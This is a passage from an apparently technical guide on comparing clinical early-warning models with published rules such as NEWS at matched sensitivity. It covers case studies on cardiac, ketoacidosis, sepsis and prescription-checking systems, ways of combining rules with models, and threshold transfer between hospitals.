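Inputs can also give a model an advantage that disappears when staff most need help. The clearest case is information from after the event. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this from the problem described earlier, in which inputs reflect a suspicion staff already have. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which some models used only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no vital signs, laboratory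 results or notes, yet came close to the published results of models with full records. Such a model may predict well but give little warning before staff have begun to act. Deleting doctors' orders from the inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because a worried team may also measure vital signs more often.

Grouping repeat alerts for only one system can distort a comparison. Boulanger's cardiac model scores each patient every five minutes. At a sensitivity of about 90%, grouping alerts from the same episode reduced them from 21.2 to 2.1 per patient-day. Boulanger had not grouped the alerts from NEWS and MEWS, so compared all three systems on ungrouped alerts. Using the grouped figure for the model alone would have made its alert rate look 90% lower, even though its predictions had not changed.

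Developers can also report only the thresholds at which their model outperforms the rule. If the two curves cross, they can choose an alert rate on the side that favours the model and accurately describe the result as a matched comparison. Readers can guard against this by asking for both full curves.

### A ladder of comparators

Researchers can separate most of these causes by testing five systems on the same patients, all matched to the published rule's sensitivity. Each system after the first adds one advantage. The table shows how much of the invented model's gain might come from each advantage.

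| System, at 80% sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms | Reduction from previous row | What the step isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | 70% | 2,850 | | |
| Re-tuned rule | 73% | 2,565 | 285 | Cut-offs fitted to local patients |
| Logistic regression on the rule's inputs | 75% | 2,375 | 190 | Fitted weights in place of whole points |
| Complex model on the rule's inputs | 76% | 2,280 | 95 | Interactions and irregular curves |
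| Complex model on all inputs | 82% | 1,710 | 570 | Information the rule doesn't use |

In this example, extra information accounts for half of the 1,140 false alarms avoided, and the complex algorithm accounts for very little. The hospital could avoid 285 of them by changing the rule's cut-offs, without buying anything. Some hospitals don't have that option, because the Royal College of Physicians asks hospitals not to alter NEWS. For them, the gain from local fitting is still a practical reason to consider a model, but it isn't evidence that machine learning is necessary.

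Researchers should include the published cut-offs when they search for re-tuned ones. If the best value is the highest or lowest they tried, they should widen the search and run it again before freezing the cut-offs.

Logistic regression needs care too, because in its basic form the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as an input increases. In *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System*, Lashen, St John and colleagues tested three models at a hospital in Abu Dhabi using only the seven inputs in NEWS. The test set had 95,755 sets of vital signs from 1,674 patients. For deterioration within 24 hours, the AUROC was 0.682 for NEWS, 0.654 for logistic regression, 0.756 for a neural network and 0.778 for XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

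Logistic regression probably did worse than NEWS because it fits a straight line to each input. Fever and low temperature are both warning signs, and NEWS gives points for either. A straight line can't rise at both ends, and the fitted weight for temperature was almost zero. XGBoost relied on temperature more than on any other input. Part of its lead over logistic regression therefore comes from recognising risk at both extremes, which NEWS already does with its scoring bands. A fairer comparison would give logistic regression those bands as inputs or let it fit curves.

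All four systems in Abu Dhabi had the same inputs, so XGBoost's lead of 0.096 over NEWS didn't come from extra information. It could have come from local fitting, interactions or both, and a re-tuned NEWS would have helped separate them. Lashen and colleagues report only AUROC and average precision, so their results don't show how many false alarms XGBoost would avoid at the sensitivity of a NEWS trigger.

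The size of each step depends on the order of the steps. A complex algorithm may add little to seven vital signs but much more to 80 inputs that affect each other. Researchers whose model has many inputs should therefore also fit logistic regression to all of them.

Small steps are also hard to measure. If two neighbouring systems on the ladder disagree on 6% of the invented hospital's 500 cases, the 95% interval for the matched difference in specificity is about 2 percentage points either way, so the complex algorithm's 1-point gain in the table could easily be due to chance.

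The ladder doesn't detect every problem. The last step counts any gain from the extra inputs as the model's, including gain from inputs that only record the staff's concern, so researchers should test those inputs separately. If the rule is the wrong one for these patients, re-tuning its cut-offs may not fix the problem.

### Beating NEWS in cardiac intensive care

Boulanger compares the cardiac model with NEWS and MEWS at matched sensitivity. The table shows alerts per patient in an eight-hour shift, which contains 96 five-minute periods. The row for random flags is calculated from the fact that a system flagging by chance has to flag 70% of all periods, or 67.2 out of 96, to catch 70% of those that precede a deterioration.

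| Alerts per shift at a sensitivity of | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 67.2 | 76.8 | 86.4 |
| MEWS | 61.4 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| NEWS | 58.7 | 71.1 | 82.8 |
| Model | 22.0 | 33.3 | 50.3 |

At a sensitivity of 70%, NEWS raises only 13% fewer alerts than random flagging. The model raises 63% fewer than NEWS and 67% fewer than random flagging, so beating NEWS was barely harder than beating chance. The MEWS figure at 80% is not properly matched, because the MEWS cut-off that reaches 80% is the same one that reaches 90%. NEWS was also at a small disadvantage because the data didn't record supplemental oxygen, so no patient received the 2 points for it.

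NEWS and MEWS are general-ward scores, so Boulanger warns that these results show a mismatch between the scores and the patients at least as clearly as they show a better model. Boulanger sees them as a reason to train scores on the patients they are meant for, not as a case against early warning scores.

Simpler models trained on the same patients provide a stronger test. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.758, XGBoost 0.805 and the full model, which combines XGBoost with two neural networks, 0.816. Resampling whole patients gave 95% intervals of 0.744 to 0.771 for logistic regression and 0.805 to 0.828 for the full model, so the full model seems to be better than logistic regression.

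Those figures come from 435,307 five-minute periods in 5,049 patients. The NEWS and MEWS figures come from a separate test group with 160,748 periods, in which the full model had an AUROC of 0.826 and NEWS had an AUROC of 0.590. If logistic regression trailed the full model by the same 0.058 in that group, it would account for about three-quarters of the full model's lead over NEWS. But logistic regression used all 86 of the full model's inputs, so its gain over NEWS combines the effects of local fitting and extra information. The study does not include a re-tuned NEWS or a model limited to the NEWS inputs, which would have separated these effects. It also gives no alert rate for logistic regression, so that rate cannot be compared with the full model's at a matched sensitivity.

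Boulanger tested for the influence of staff behaviour. Of the 86 inputs, 29 record things such as the time since the last nursing entry and whether anyone had ordered a lactate test, and contain no measurement of the patient.

| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 86 | 0.815 |
| 57 without the records of care | 0.808 |
| 29 records of care only | 0.767 |

The records of care predict deterioration well on their own, either because sicker patients get more attention or because staff have already noticed a problem. The data don't show which. Removing all 29 of these inputs lowers performance by only 0.007, about as much as the neural networks' results varied when Boulanger retrained them. Boulanger therefore recommends testing the version without them in a future trial, because a success would be easier to interpret. Even that version may still reflect some staff concern indirectly, through the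 remaining measurements.

### Crossing curves in a ketoacidosis simulation

*Simulation-Based Development, Stress Testing, and External Physiological Benchmarking* (Alharbi, 2026) compares rules and models for predicting diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids called ketones in the blood. A computer program generated 15 hours of readings for each of the study's 20,000 synthetic patients, so the results can't show how well any of these systems would work on real people. They are useful here because Alharbi could change the program and the comparison to find out where the model's advantage came from.

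The best rule raised an alert when the main blood ketone was at least 2.75 mmol/L and rising by at least 0.24 mmol/L an hour. The full XGBoost model used recent ketone and glucose levels, heart rate and breathing rate, and a smaller one used only ketones and glucose. An alert counted as correct if ketoacidosis followed within two hours, so earlier alerts counted as false. Alharbi tuned every system on validation data, aiming for at least 90% sensitivity with as few false alerts as possible, and then tested them on 3,000 other synthetic patients, 449 of whom developed ketoacidosis.

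| | Sensitivity | False alerts per patient-day |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, as submitted | 98.9% | 1.060 |
| Full model, as submitted | 89.5% | 0.456 |
| Full model at the rule's sensitivity | 99.1% | 1.295 |
| Rule at the full model's alert rate | 26.9% | 0.447 |
| Re-tuned rule | 91.5% | 0.761 |
| Ketone and glucose model, as submitted | 91.8% | 0.624 |

As submitted, the full model raised 57% fewer false alerts than the rule but missed 42 more patients. When Alharbi lowered the model's threshold to match the rule's sensitivity, the model raised about 22% more false alerts than the rule. When Alharbi restricted the rule to the model's alert rate, the rule found only about a quarter of the cases.

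The two curves cross, so neither system is better at every setting. If real patients behaved like these synthetic ones, a ward that must catch nearly every case would do better with the rule, while a ward that could tolerate only one false alert per patient every two days would do better with the model. Alharbi added the matched comparisons during peer review and chose their thresholds on the test data, so they describe only these patients. They still change the conclusion a reader would draw from the two submitted settings.

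Alharbi also tuned the rule over too narrow a range, and the cut-off chosen for the rate of rise was the highest value tried. A wider search on the validation data more than doubled that cut-off, to 0.54 mmol/L an hour. On the test data, the re-tuned rule found 411 cases and the ketone and glucose model found 412, so their sensitivities were almost exactly matched. The model raised 18% fewer false alerts than the re-tuned rule, compared with 41% fewer than the original rule. More than half of the model's apparent advantage in false alerts therefore came from comparing it with a less sensitive, poorly tuned version of the rule. The 26.9% figure may also be too low, if adjusting both cut-offs together would find more cases at that alert rate.

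The full model still looks better than the re-tuned rule because it raised 40% fewer false alerts, though it found nine fewer cases. But some of its accuracy came from clues that the simulation created by accident. Ketones rose early in patients heading for ketoacidosis, often before their glucose did. So among patients whose ketones had already reached 3.0 mmol/L, median glucose was only 153 mg/dL in those heading for typical ketoacidosis, compared with 305 mg/dL in those with high glucose but no ketoacidosis, and a model could learn to treat lower glucose as a warning sign.

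Real readings don't support that pattern. Alharbi compared the simulation with 854 paired ketone and glucose readings from 165 adults in a diabetes trial. At every ketone level, median glucose was at least 109 mg/dL higher in the real patients than in the synthetic ones. But the trial had no cases of ketoacidosis, so it can't show how glucose changes as the condition develops.

Alharbi then removed the artificial clues from glucose, heart rate and breathing rate and retrained both models. The full model's average precision fell from 0.657 to 0.516, and the smaller model's from 0.604 to 0.514. Heart rate and breathing rate no longer noticeably improved average precision. Average precision covers every threshold, so these results don't show how many fewer false alerts the retrained models would raise than the re-tuned rule at the same sensitivity.

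Some of the advantage may have survived. In the original simulation, logistic regression on the current ketone level and its recent rise had an average precision of only 0.262. The models used a longer ketone history, and their most important input was the average level over the past hour. A hospital could test whether a rule that used the same average would perform as well.

The comparison also put the model at a disadvantage in one respect, because it counted an alert as false if the patient developed ketoacidosis more than two hours later. These early alerts made up 40% of the full model's false alerts and 16% of the rule's. Leaving them out reduces the full model's false alert rate from 0.456 to 0.274 per day and the rule's from 1.060 to 0.891. Whether early alerts would help depends on what staff could do with several hours' notice.

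### Complex models against simple ones

Many studies compare complex algorithms with logistic regression, and the complex algorithms often do no better. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2019 review of 145 such comparisons, all on tabular data and with a low risk of bias. On average, machine learning had no advantage in AUROC. The review provides little evidence on other measures, because 79% of the studies it covered did not check whether the estimated risks were accurate.

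This evidence concerns only part of the gap between a model and a rule. Logistic regression fitted to local data with 80 inputs is itself a learned model, and it could easily beat NEWS while matching XGBoost. A tie between two learned models therefore does not show that a hospital's published rule is good enough.

Hu and colleagues argue that the data matter more than the algorithm. Tabular clinical datasets often have a modest number of patients, noisy measurements and a few well-chosen inputs with fairly simple effects, which suits logistic regression. Complex algorithms do better with very large datasets, many interacting inputs, long series of measurements, images or text. Hu and colleagues cite research in which random forests, which average many decision trees, could need more than 20 times as many events per input as logistic regression.

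The hospital studies described earlier fit this account, since eCART's developers had far more training data than the Wigan team, whose first three models performed worse than NEWS2. But a large dataset isn't sufficient, because the complex model in the even larger Danish study added little net benefit.

Small datasets also make results erratic. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen a blocked artery. Regression models had a mean AUROC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The models came from different studies, so the averages aren't directly comparable, but the wide range among machine-learning models suggests that some of the highest scores reflect overfitting, in which a model learns quirks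 of its training data.

*Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* found more direct signs of overfitting in models for patients with a previous heart attack. Complex models did very well on their training data, but on validation data their C-index, a measure similar to AUROC, was 0.76, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression.

A simple rule can be hard to beat when little changes from one assessment to the next. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares learned models with a rule that forecasts each answer in a patient's next clinical assessment by copying the last one. Copying was right 96.2% of the time, and the models had no consistent advantage. Many of the answers were zeros that followed automatically from a single reply of "no organ dysfunction". Excluding those zeros, copying was right 94.0% of the time. But a rule that copies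 the last answer can never predict a change, so it would be useless as an early warning despite its accuracy. A matched comparison on sensitivity to changes would show this.

NEWS2 is a stronger baseline on general wards than in intensive care. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* cites a 2023 evaluation in which NEWS2 matched or beat 36 other early warning scores in 120 of 123 patient groups. A model that beats NEWS2 on a general ward has therefore passed a harder test.

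Extra inputs can also fail to help. *Development and validation of a transformer model-based early warning score* tested a neural network on emergency patients from an outside dataset. For septic shock, the full version had an AUROC of 0.872, about the same as the 0.874 of MEWS, while a version limited to vital signs reached 0.905. The full version beat MEWS for the other three outcomes, including admission to intensive care, but the vital-signs version was better for all four. After the researchers retrained both versions on 1% of the new data, the full version had the higher AUROC for septic shock, 0.903 against 0.878. The extra inputs contained useful information, but the original model could not use it properly with the new patients.

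A tie between models in a small study is only weak evidence that they perform equally well. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* compares models that predict recovery after surgery to remove a collection of blood around the brain. With the same five inputs, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.881 and XGBoost 0.885. The paper calculates that, with only 78 patients, the study could reliably detect a difference between models only if the difference was at least about 0.031. It still prefers logistic regression for routine use because it is easier to understand.

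That preference is reasonable when the two perform about equally well at the sensitivity a hospital needs. Hu and colleagues note that researchers can turn a logistic regression into a printed score chart. If the invented hospital found that logistic regression on all the inputs avoided nearly all of the 1,140 false alarms, it could use such a chart as its new rule.

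## Combining the rule with the model

A hospital that has both a rule and a model can use them together. Staff could respond when either system flags a patient, or only when both do. The model could cancel some of the rule's flags, or run only on patients the rule has selected. Developers could also give the rule's result to the model as an input. Each arrangement creates a new system with its own operating point, so it needs a matched comparison too.

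### Either flag or both

The disagreement counts at matched sensitivity give the operating points of the two simplest combinations at the invented hospital. The last column shows how many cases the model alone would find at the same false-positive rate, assuming its curve is straight between its four known points.

| System | Cases found | False alarms | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Cases found by the model alone |
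|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 400 | 2,850 | 80% | 30% | 450 |
| Model | 400 | 1,710 | 80% | 18% | 400 |
| Either flags | 460 | 3,360 | 92% | 35.4% | 461 |
| Both flag | 340 | 1,200 | 68% | 12.6% | 355 |

Accepting a flag from either the rule or the model finds 60 more cases than the model alone at its current threshold. But lowering the model's threshold would find just as many with no more false alarms, so adding the rule gains nothing. Requiring both flags reduces false alarms to 1,200, but the model alone would find 15 more cases with the same number of false alarms.

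An unmatched report can make both the "either" and the "both" combination look like improvements. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2024) show in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* that an "either" combination is never less sensitive or more specific than its parts, while a "both" combination is never more sensitive or less specific. A paper could therefore advertise the higher sensitivity of "either" or the higher specificity of "both", whatever the quality of the second system. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives limits for the measure that gets worse. The false-positive rate of "either" can't exceed the sum of the two systems' rates (48% here), and the sensitivity of "both" can't fall below the sum of their sensitivities minus one (60%).

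### Cancelling flags and testing in sequence

Using the model to cancel the rule's flags is a form of "both", because a patient stays flagged only if the model's score also reaches a threshold. That threshold is usually lower than in other forms of "both". To avoid losing cases, the hospital would cancel a flag only when the score is very low.

Suppose the invented hospital uses the model's lowest threshold, where it has a sensitivity of 94% and a false-positive rate of 40%. The model cancels 600 of the rule's 2,850 false alarms and 12 of its 400 correct flags. That leaves 2,250 false alarms and 388 cases found, which is 50 fewer false alarms for each case lost. Many hospitals would accept that trade, but replacing the rule with the model could do better, finding the same 388 cases with about 1,570 false alarms. Cancelling alerts may also conflict with the Royal College of Physicians' request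 not to alter the NEWS triggers, since cancelling an alert at a total of 5 has much the same effect as raising the trigger for that patient.

Running the model only on patients the rule has flagged gives the same accuracy as running both on everyone and requiring both to flag a patient, but it takes fewer tests, as Böttcher and colleagues point out. The invented hospital would run the model on 3,250 patients instead of 10,000, which matters if the model needs an extra blood test. The Danish finding that a complex model gained most among patients with a high NEWS also supports this arrangement.

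The drawback is that the model never sees the 100 of 500 cases the rule misses, so the combined sensitivity can't exceed 80%. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give the same warning about any sequence that starts with an insensitive test. They add that accuracy estimates are generally biased if researchers ignore how patients were selected. Among the patients the rule flags, the invented model has a sensitivity of 340 ÷ 400, or 85%, and a specificity of 1,650 ÷ 2,850, or 58%. Across all patients, its sensitivity at the same threshold is 80% and its specificity is 82%. So a developer's published figures for a whole ward don't show how the model would perform as a second step.

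Fanshawe and colleagues also describe a compromise called "believe the extreme", which uses the second test only when the first gives an uncertain result. A ward could call the emergency team for every NEWS of 7 or more and consult the model only for scores of 5 or 6. The model could then cancel an urgent review but not an emergency call.

### When two systems do better than one

Combining helps most when the two systems make their mistakes on different patients. Let a and b be their sensitivities, and let φ be the correlation between their flags among patients with the condition. A φ of 0 means that knowing one system's flag says nothing about the other's, and a φ of 1 means that they always agree. Then

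sensitivity of "both" = a × b + φ × √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))

sensitivity of "either" = a + b − sensitivity of "both"

The same formulas give the combined false-positive rates if a and b are the individual false-positive rates and φ is the correlation among patients without the condition.

If φ were 0 in both groups at the invented hospital, "both" would have a sensitivity of 64% and a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and "either" would have a sensitivity of 96% and a false-positive rate of 42.6%. Extending the nearest straight stretches of the model's curve suggests that the model alone could reach sensitivities of at most about 59% and 95% at those false-positive rates, so each combination would beat it. With the actual correlations of 0.25 among cases and 0.41 among non-cases, the advantage disappears. This is likely when a rule and a model use the same vital signs, because a patient who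 breathes fast for a harmless reason may set off both.

*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to whole ROC curves. It considers an AI system that reads mammograms before a radiologist does. In a rule-out arrangement, the AI clears women with low scores and the radiologist reads the rest, so a woman is recalled only if the AI does not clear her and the radiologist finds her scan suspicious. In a rule-in arrangement, a high AI score is enough for a recall, and the radiologist can recall others.

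Their proofs use copulas, functions that join two score distributions into a joint one with a chosen correlation. The area under the rule-out curve grows when the AI and the radiologist agree more on women with cancer and less on women without it. More agreement on the cancers means the AI clears fewer women whom the radiologist would have recalled correctly, and less agreement on healthy women lets it remove more false recalls. The area under the rule-in curve grows when the two agree less on women with cancer and more on women without it.

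In a Swedish dataset with 873 cancers and 7,850 healthy controls, the correlation between the AI's score and the radiologist's decision was 0.67 among women with cancer and 0.07 among healthy women, which is close to the ideal pattern for rule-out. When Mastrianni and colleagues set the AI to clear half of the healthy women, the radiologist's specificity rose by 4 to 7 percentage points across four breast-density groups, while sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 points. In the group with the least dense breasts, the false-positive rate fell from 11.7% to 4.6%.

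An AI could help radiologists even when it was less accurate than they were. On American images, the AI had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with an estimated 0.85 for the radiologists. When it cleared 70% of the healthy images, specificity rose from 77% to 93%, but sensitivity fell from 76% to 62%. The combination still had higher sensitivity than the radiologists alone at the same false-positive rate, although the researchers estimated the radiologists' curve from a single operating point.

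Beating the AI alone was harder. In the Swedish data, the combination beat it over part of the range when the AI cleared 80% of healthy women, but generally not when it cleared 40% or 20%. In a Dutch set of 150 mammograms, every combination beat the radiologist but none beat the AI. All these results are projections from past readings and assume that radiologists wouldn't change their thresholds after the AI had removed the easiest scans.

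The same logic applies to a model that cancels a rule's alarms. The hospital should check whether the model gives high scores to the cases the rule finds and low scores to the patients the rule flags wrongly. If the invented systems had the Swedish correlations, requiring both flags would find about 374 cases with 630 false alarms, far better than the model alone could do at that rate. This is a rough illustration, because the Swedish figures relate a yes-or-no decision to a continuous score. A rule and a model are more likely to resemble the Swedish pair if they use different information, such as a nurse's stated concern and a set of laboratory results.

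### The rule's result as an input

The "either" and "both" combinations treat all the model's flags alike, whether a score is just above the threshold or far above it. Giving the rule's result to the model as an input keeps the difference between these scores. McIntosh and Pepe (2002) prove in *Combining several screening tests* that the probability of disease given all the available markers has the highest possible ROC curve, so no other way of combining those markers can find more cases at any false-positive rate.

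The four groups at the invented hospital show how this works with two yes-or-no results:

| | Cases | Patients | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 340 | 1,540 | 22.1% |
| Only the model flags | 60 | 570 | 10.5% |
| Only the rule flags | 60 | 1,710 | 3.5% |
| Neither flags | 40 | 6,180 | 0.6% |

The best strategy flags the groups in that order, first using "both", then the model alone, then "either". Using the rule alone would flag the 3.5% group before the 10.5% group.

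In the table, patients the model flags are twice as likely to have the condition if the rule flags them too. The rule may add information, or those patients may just have higher model scores. To find out, researchers can compare patients with the same score. If the condition is still more common among those the rule flags, the rule adds information that the model lacks or doesn't use. A simple test is to fit a logistic regression with the score and the rule's flag as its two inputs.

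McIntosh and Pepe's result implies that a rule calculated from vital signs can't add anything to a model that gives the true probability based on those signs. A fitted model only approximates that probability, so the rule may still help. The Wigan model of Joshi and colleagues includes the vital signs, the highest NEWS2 of the past 12 hours and the recent trend in NEWS2. A rising NEWS2 was strongly associated with deterioration in the next 12 hours. The model fits a straight line to each input, as logistic regression did in Abu Dhabi, so it probably benefits from NEWS2's scoring bands.

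The Wigan data also allow a fairer comparison than the one between the model's red alert and a NEWS2 of 7. On live patients, the amber alert had a sensitivity of 20% and a PPV of 45%, while a NEWS2 of 9 or more had a sensitivity of 18% and a PPV of 23%. At nearly equal sensitivity, the model had about twice the PPV of NEWS2, compared with almost four times in the red alert comparison. Even the smaller ratio is uncertain because there were only 86 deteriorations.

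If the hospital knows which operating point it needs, developers can choose the weights for that point. In *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, Meisner, Carone and colleagues propose combining markers to maximize sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate, so the weights are fitted at the matched specificity.

### BiAlert Sepsis

A rule may add little to a strong model, as the Spanish sepsis study shows. Borges-Sa and colleagues built BiAlert by combining a random forest with the Sepsis-2 criteria. The table gives results per 100 episodes.

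| | Sepsis found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule (Sepsis-2 with qSOFA) | 18.6 | 21.7 | 93% | 73% |
| Random forest alone | 18.7 | 13.7 | 93% | 83% |
| BiAlert (forest with Sepsis-2) | 18.7 | 13.1 | 93% | 84% |

The main result is that BiAlert produced 39.6% fewer false positives than the rule, 13.1% compared with 21.7%. The paper calls these percentages false-positive rates, but it divides by all episodes, including those with sepsis. Dividing by the episodes without sepsis gives 27% for the rule and 16% for BiAlert. The relative reduction is the same with either denominator, and the sensitivities are within about half a percentage point of each other, so the comparison is sound in that respect.

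The random forest accounts for nearly all of the gain. Replacing the rule with the forest removes 8.0 false alarms per 100 episodes, and adding Sepsis-2 removes another 0.6. The AUROCs with and without Sepsis-2 did not differ significantly, and adding qSOFA as well brought specificity back to 83%. The small gain from Sepsis-2 may be overstated, because the study's labels also relied on SIRS criteria. The forest also had access to many of the signs in Sepsis-2, so the rule could add little information.

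Borges-Sa and colleagues say that they combined the rule and the model by majority vote, but two votes can't form a majority when they differ. The results rule out requiring both flags, which would have limited sensitivity to the 88% of Sepsis-2 alone. They also rule out accepting either flag, which would have produced at least the 18.4 false alarms per 100 episodes that Sepsis-2 alone raised. The rule must have been one vote among several or a weighted input. A hospital would need the exact method to reproduce the operating point.

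The figures also imply that 20% of the scored episodes involved sepsis, compared with 5.4% of the whole cohort, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same at a prevalence of 5.4%, BiAlert's PPV would be about 25% instead of the 59% in the table, and the rule's would be 16% instead of 46%.

### Keeping a readable rule as a safety net

Some hospitals may want to keep the rule even if it adds no accuracy, because staff can check it by hand and it still works if the model's data feed fails. It can also cover dangers too rare for a model to learn from past records. Jercich, in *Machine learning-based CDS can accurately intercept Rx errors, study finds*, quotes the developers of a French prescription checker making this argument for combining machine learning with expert rules. Their system caught 74% of the orders that needed a pharmacist, and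 they said none of the errors it missed were life-threatening.

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design on prescriptions for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, at three Korean hospitals. The system set a prescription's risk to 1 if any of more than 1,100 written rules flagged it, and otherwise used the model's estimate. This "either" logic missed none of the 120 prescriptions that pharmacists judged to need a change, but it raised alerts on 19% to 32% of all prescriptions.

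At the hospital with the most alerts, 188 of the 310 came only from the rules, 111 only from the model and 11 from both. Jeong and colleagues don't report which part found the 82 real errors, so the small overlap doesn't show that each part caught errors the other missed. They think that missing laboratory results caused many of the model's alerts there. They also don't test the model alone at the same alert rate, so the results can't show whether the rules were necessary. Raising the model's threshold can't bring the number of alerts below 199, because the rules would still flag that many prescriptions.

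The invented hospital would face the same problem. If it bought the model to reduce alarms but kept the rule running alongside it, false alarms would rise from 2,850 to 3,360 instead of falling to 1,710. Joshi and colleagues recommend using their model alongside NEWS2, partly to reduce alert fatigue. But extra amber and red alerts can't reduce the workload unless staff may respond less urgently to a NEWS2 alert that the model doesn't support.

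Compared with the model alone, the safety net finds 60 more cases and raises 1,650 more false alarms. Lowering the model's threshold to find the same 60 cases would add about 1,615 false alarms, only about 35 fewer. That difference is small enough to accept for a backup that staff can understand, provided the hospital wants a sensitivity of 92% and can handle the alarms.

Adding only the rule's most extreme triggers to the model could raise fewer false alarms than adding the whole rule. Suppose these triggers found 20 cases the model missed and raised 300 extra false alarms. Lowering the model's threshold to find 20 more cases would add about 456, so the triggers would be the better way to find them. Total false alarms would be 2,010, still well below the 2,850 that the full rule raises now.

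## From matched accuracy to patient care

A matched result applies to one group of patients at one threshold. The hospital benefits from it only if the match holds for the patients it treats next and the alerts change what staff do.

### Why a threshold may not transfer

Suppose a second hospital buys the invented model and copies its frozen threshold, which gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 82% at the first hospital. Doctors at the second hospital order fewer blood tests, so more of the model's inputs are missing and its scores are slightly lower. The same threshold therefore gives a lower sensitivity of 70% and a higher specificity of 88%. If this hospital also has 500 cases among 10,000 patients, the model finds 350 of them instead of 400 and raises 1,140 false alarms instead of 1,710. Staff would probably notice the drop in alarms long before they noticed the 50 extra missed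 cases.

The second hospital has to match the model to the rule's sensitivity on its own patients. It can't just aim for a sensitivity of 80%, because the rule's operating point also differs between hospitals.

A different mix of patients can move the operating point even if the model works equally well for each kind of patient. Tuttle and colleagues report how the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model performed by age at a threshold of 25:

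| Age | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 34 to 69 | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| Over 69 | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| All patients | 62.0% | 87.6% |

About a quarter of these hospital stays involved patients over 69. Suppose another hospital had 50% of its stays in that group and 10% in the youngest group, with the same sensitivity, specificity and sepsis rate at each age. Its overall sensitivity would be about 65% and its specificity about 81%. It would have about 1,850 false alarms per 10,000 stays, compared with about 1,200 here.

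### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

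The first version also did poorly in two county emergency departments in 2023. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* used Epic's recommended threshold of 6. The model raised an alert in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis, or 41%, but its sensitivity within a six-hour window was 14.7%. The median lead time was 0 minutes, so about half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis.

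The second version, released in 2022, uses many small decision trees instead of logistic regression, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the first version. The study covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. For each health system, the researchers found the cutoff score that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

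| Health system | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 96% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its cases. Some of the variation may come from tuning, which gave each system a slightly different model.

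Resetting the threshold restores the sensitivity but not the specificity. At a sensitivity of 60%, the false-positive rate was 17% at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth. A hospital therefore has to measure the model's gain over the hand-written rule locally, even after matching the two.

The researchers suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The model also did worse at the two academic centres than at the two systems with community or safety-net hospitals, which had lower sepsis rates and shorter stays.

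Testing habits also affected the results. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count yet. This removed 30% of septic patients at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. NEWS needs only bedside measurements, so it could flag some of these patients at triage. A comparison with NEWS should include them, although an alert so close to sepsis onset may not give staff much extra time.

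The second version is still a clear improvement on the first. At 60% sensitivity, PPV ranged from 13% to 26% for the second version and from 7% to 14% for the first. But staff would have to handle 21 to 35 of the second version's alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

### Running silently and matching again

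A hospital can find out whether a published match holds for its own patients before any of them depend on the model:

1. Run the model and an automated version of the rule on live data, with the model's scores hidden from staff.
2. Match the model's threshold to the rule on these patients, then freeze it along with the software version and the settings for silencing repeat alerts.
3. Compare the two systems on a new group of patients, with the model's scores still hidden.
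4. Turn on the model's alerts and monitor them.
5. Repeat the process after any major change to the model, the records or the patients.

Dutta and colleagues did a silent run of this kind but did not compare the model with a rule. They trained the second version of the Epic model on about 250,000 visits to their own hospitals in early 2023. They then ran it unchanged on new patients from March to August 2024, a period with 5,832 cases of sepsis under the definition used in training. At a threshold of 9, the model had a sensitivity of 82% and a false-positive rate of 19%. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Because of this variation, a hospital should check the match separately in each type of unit.

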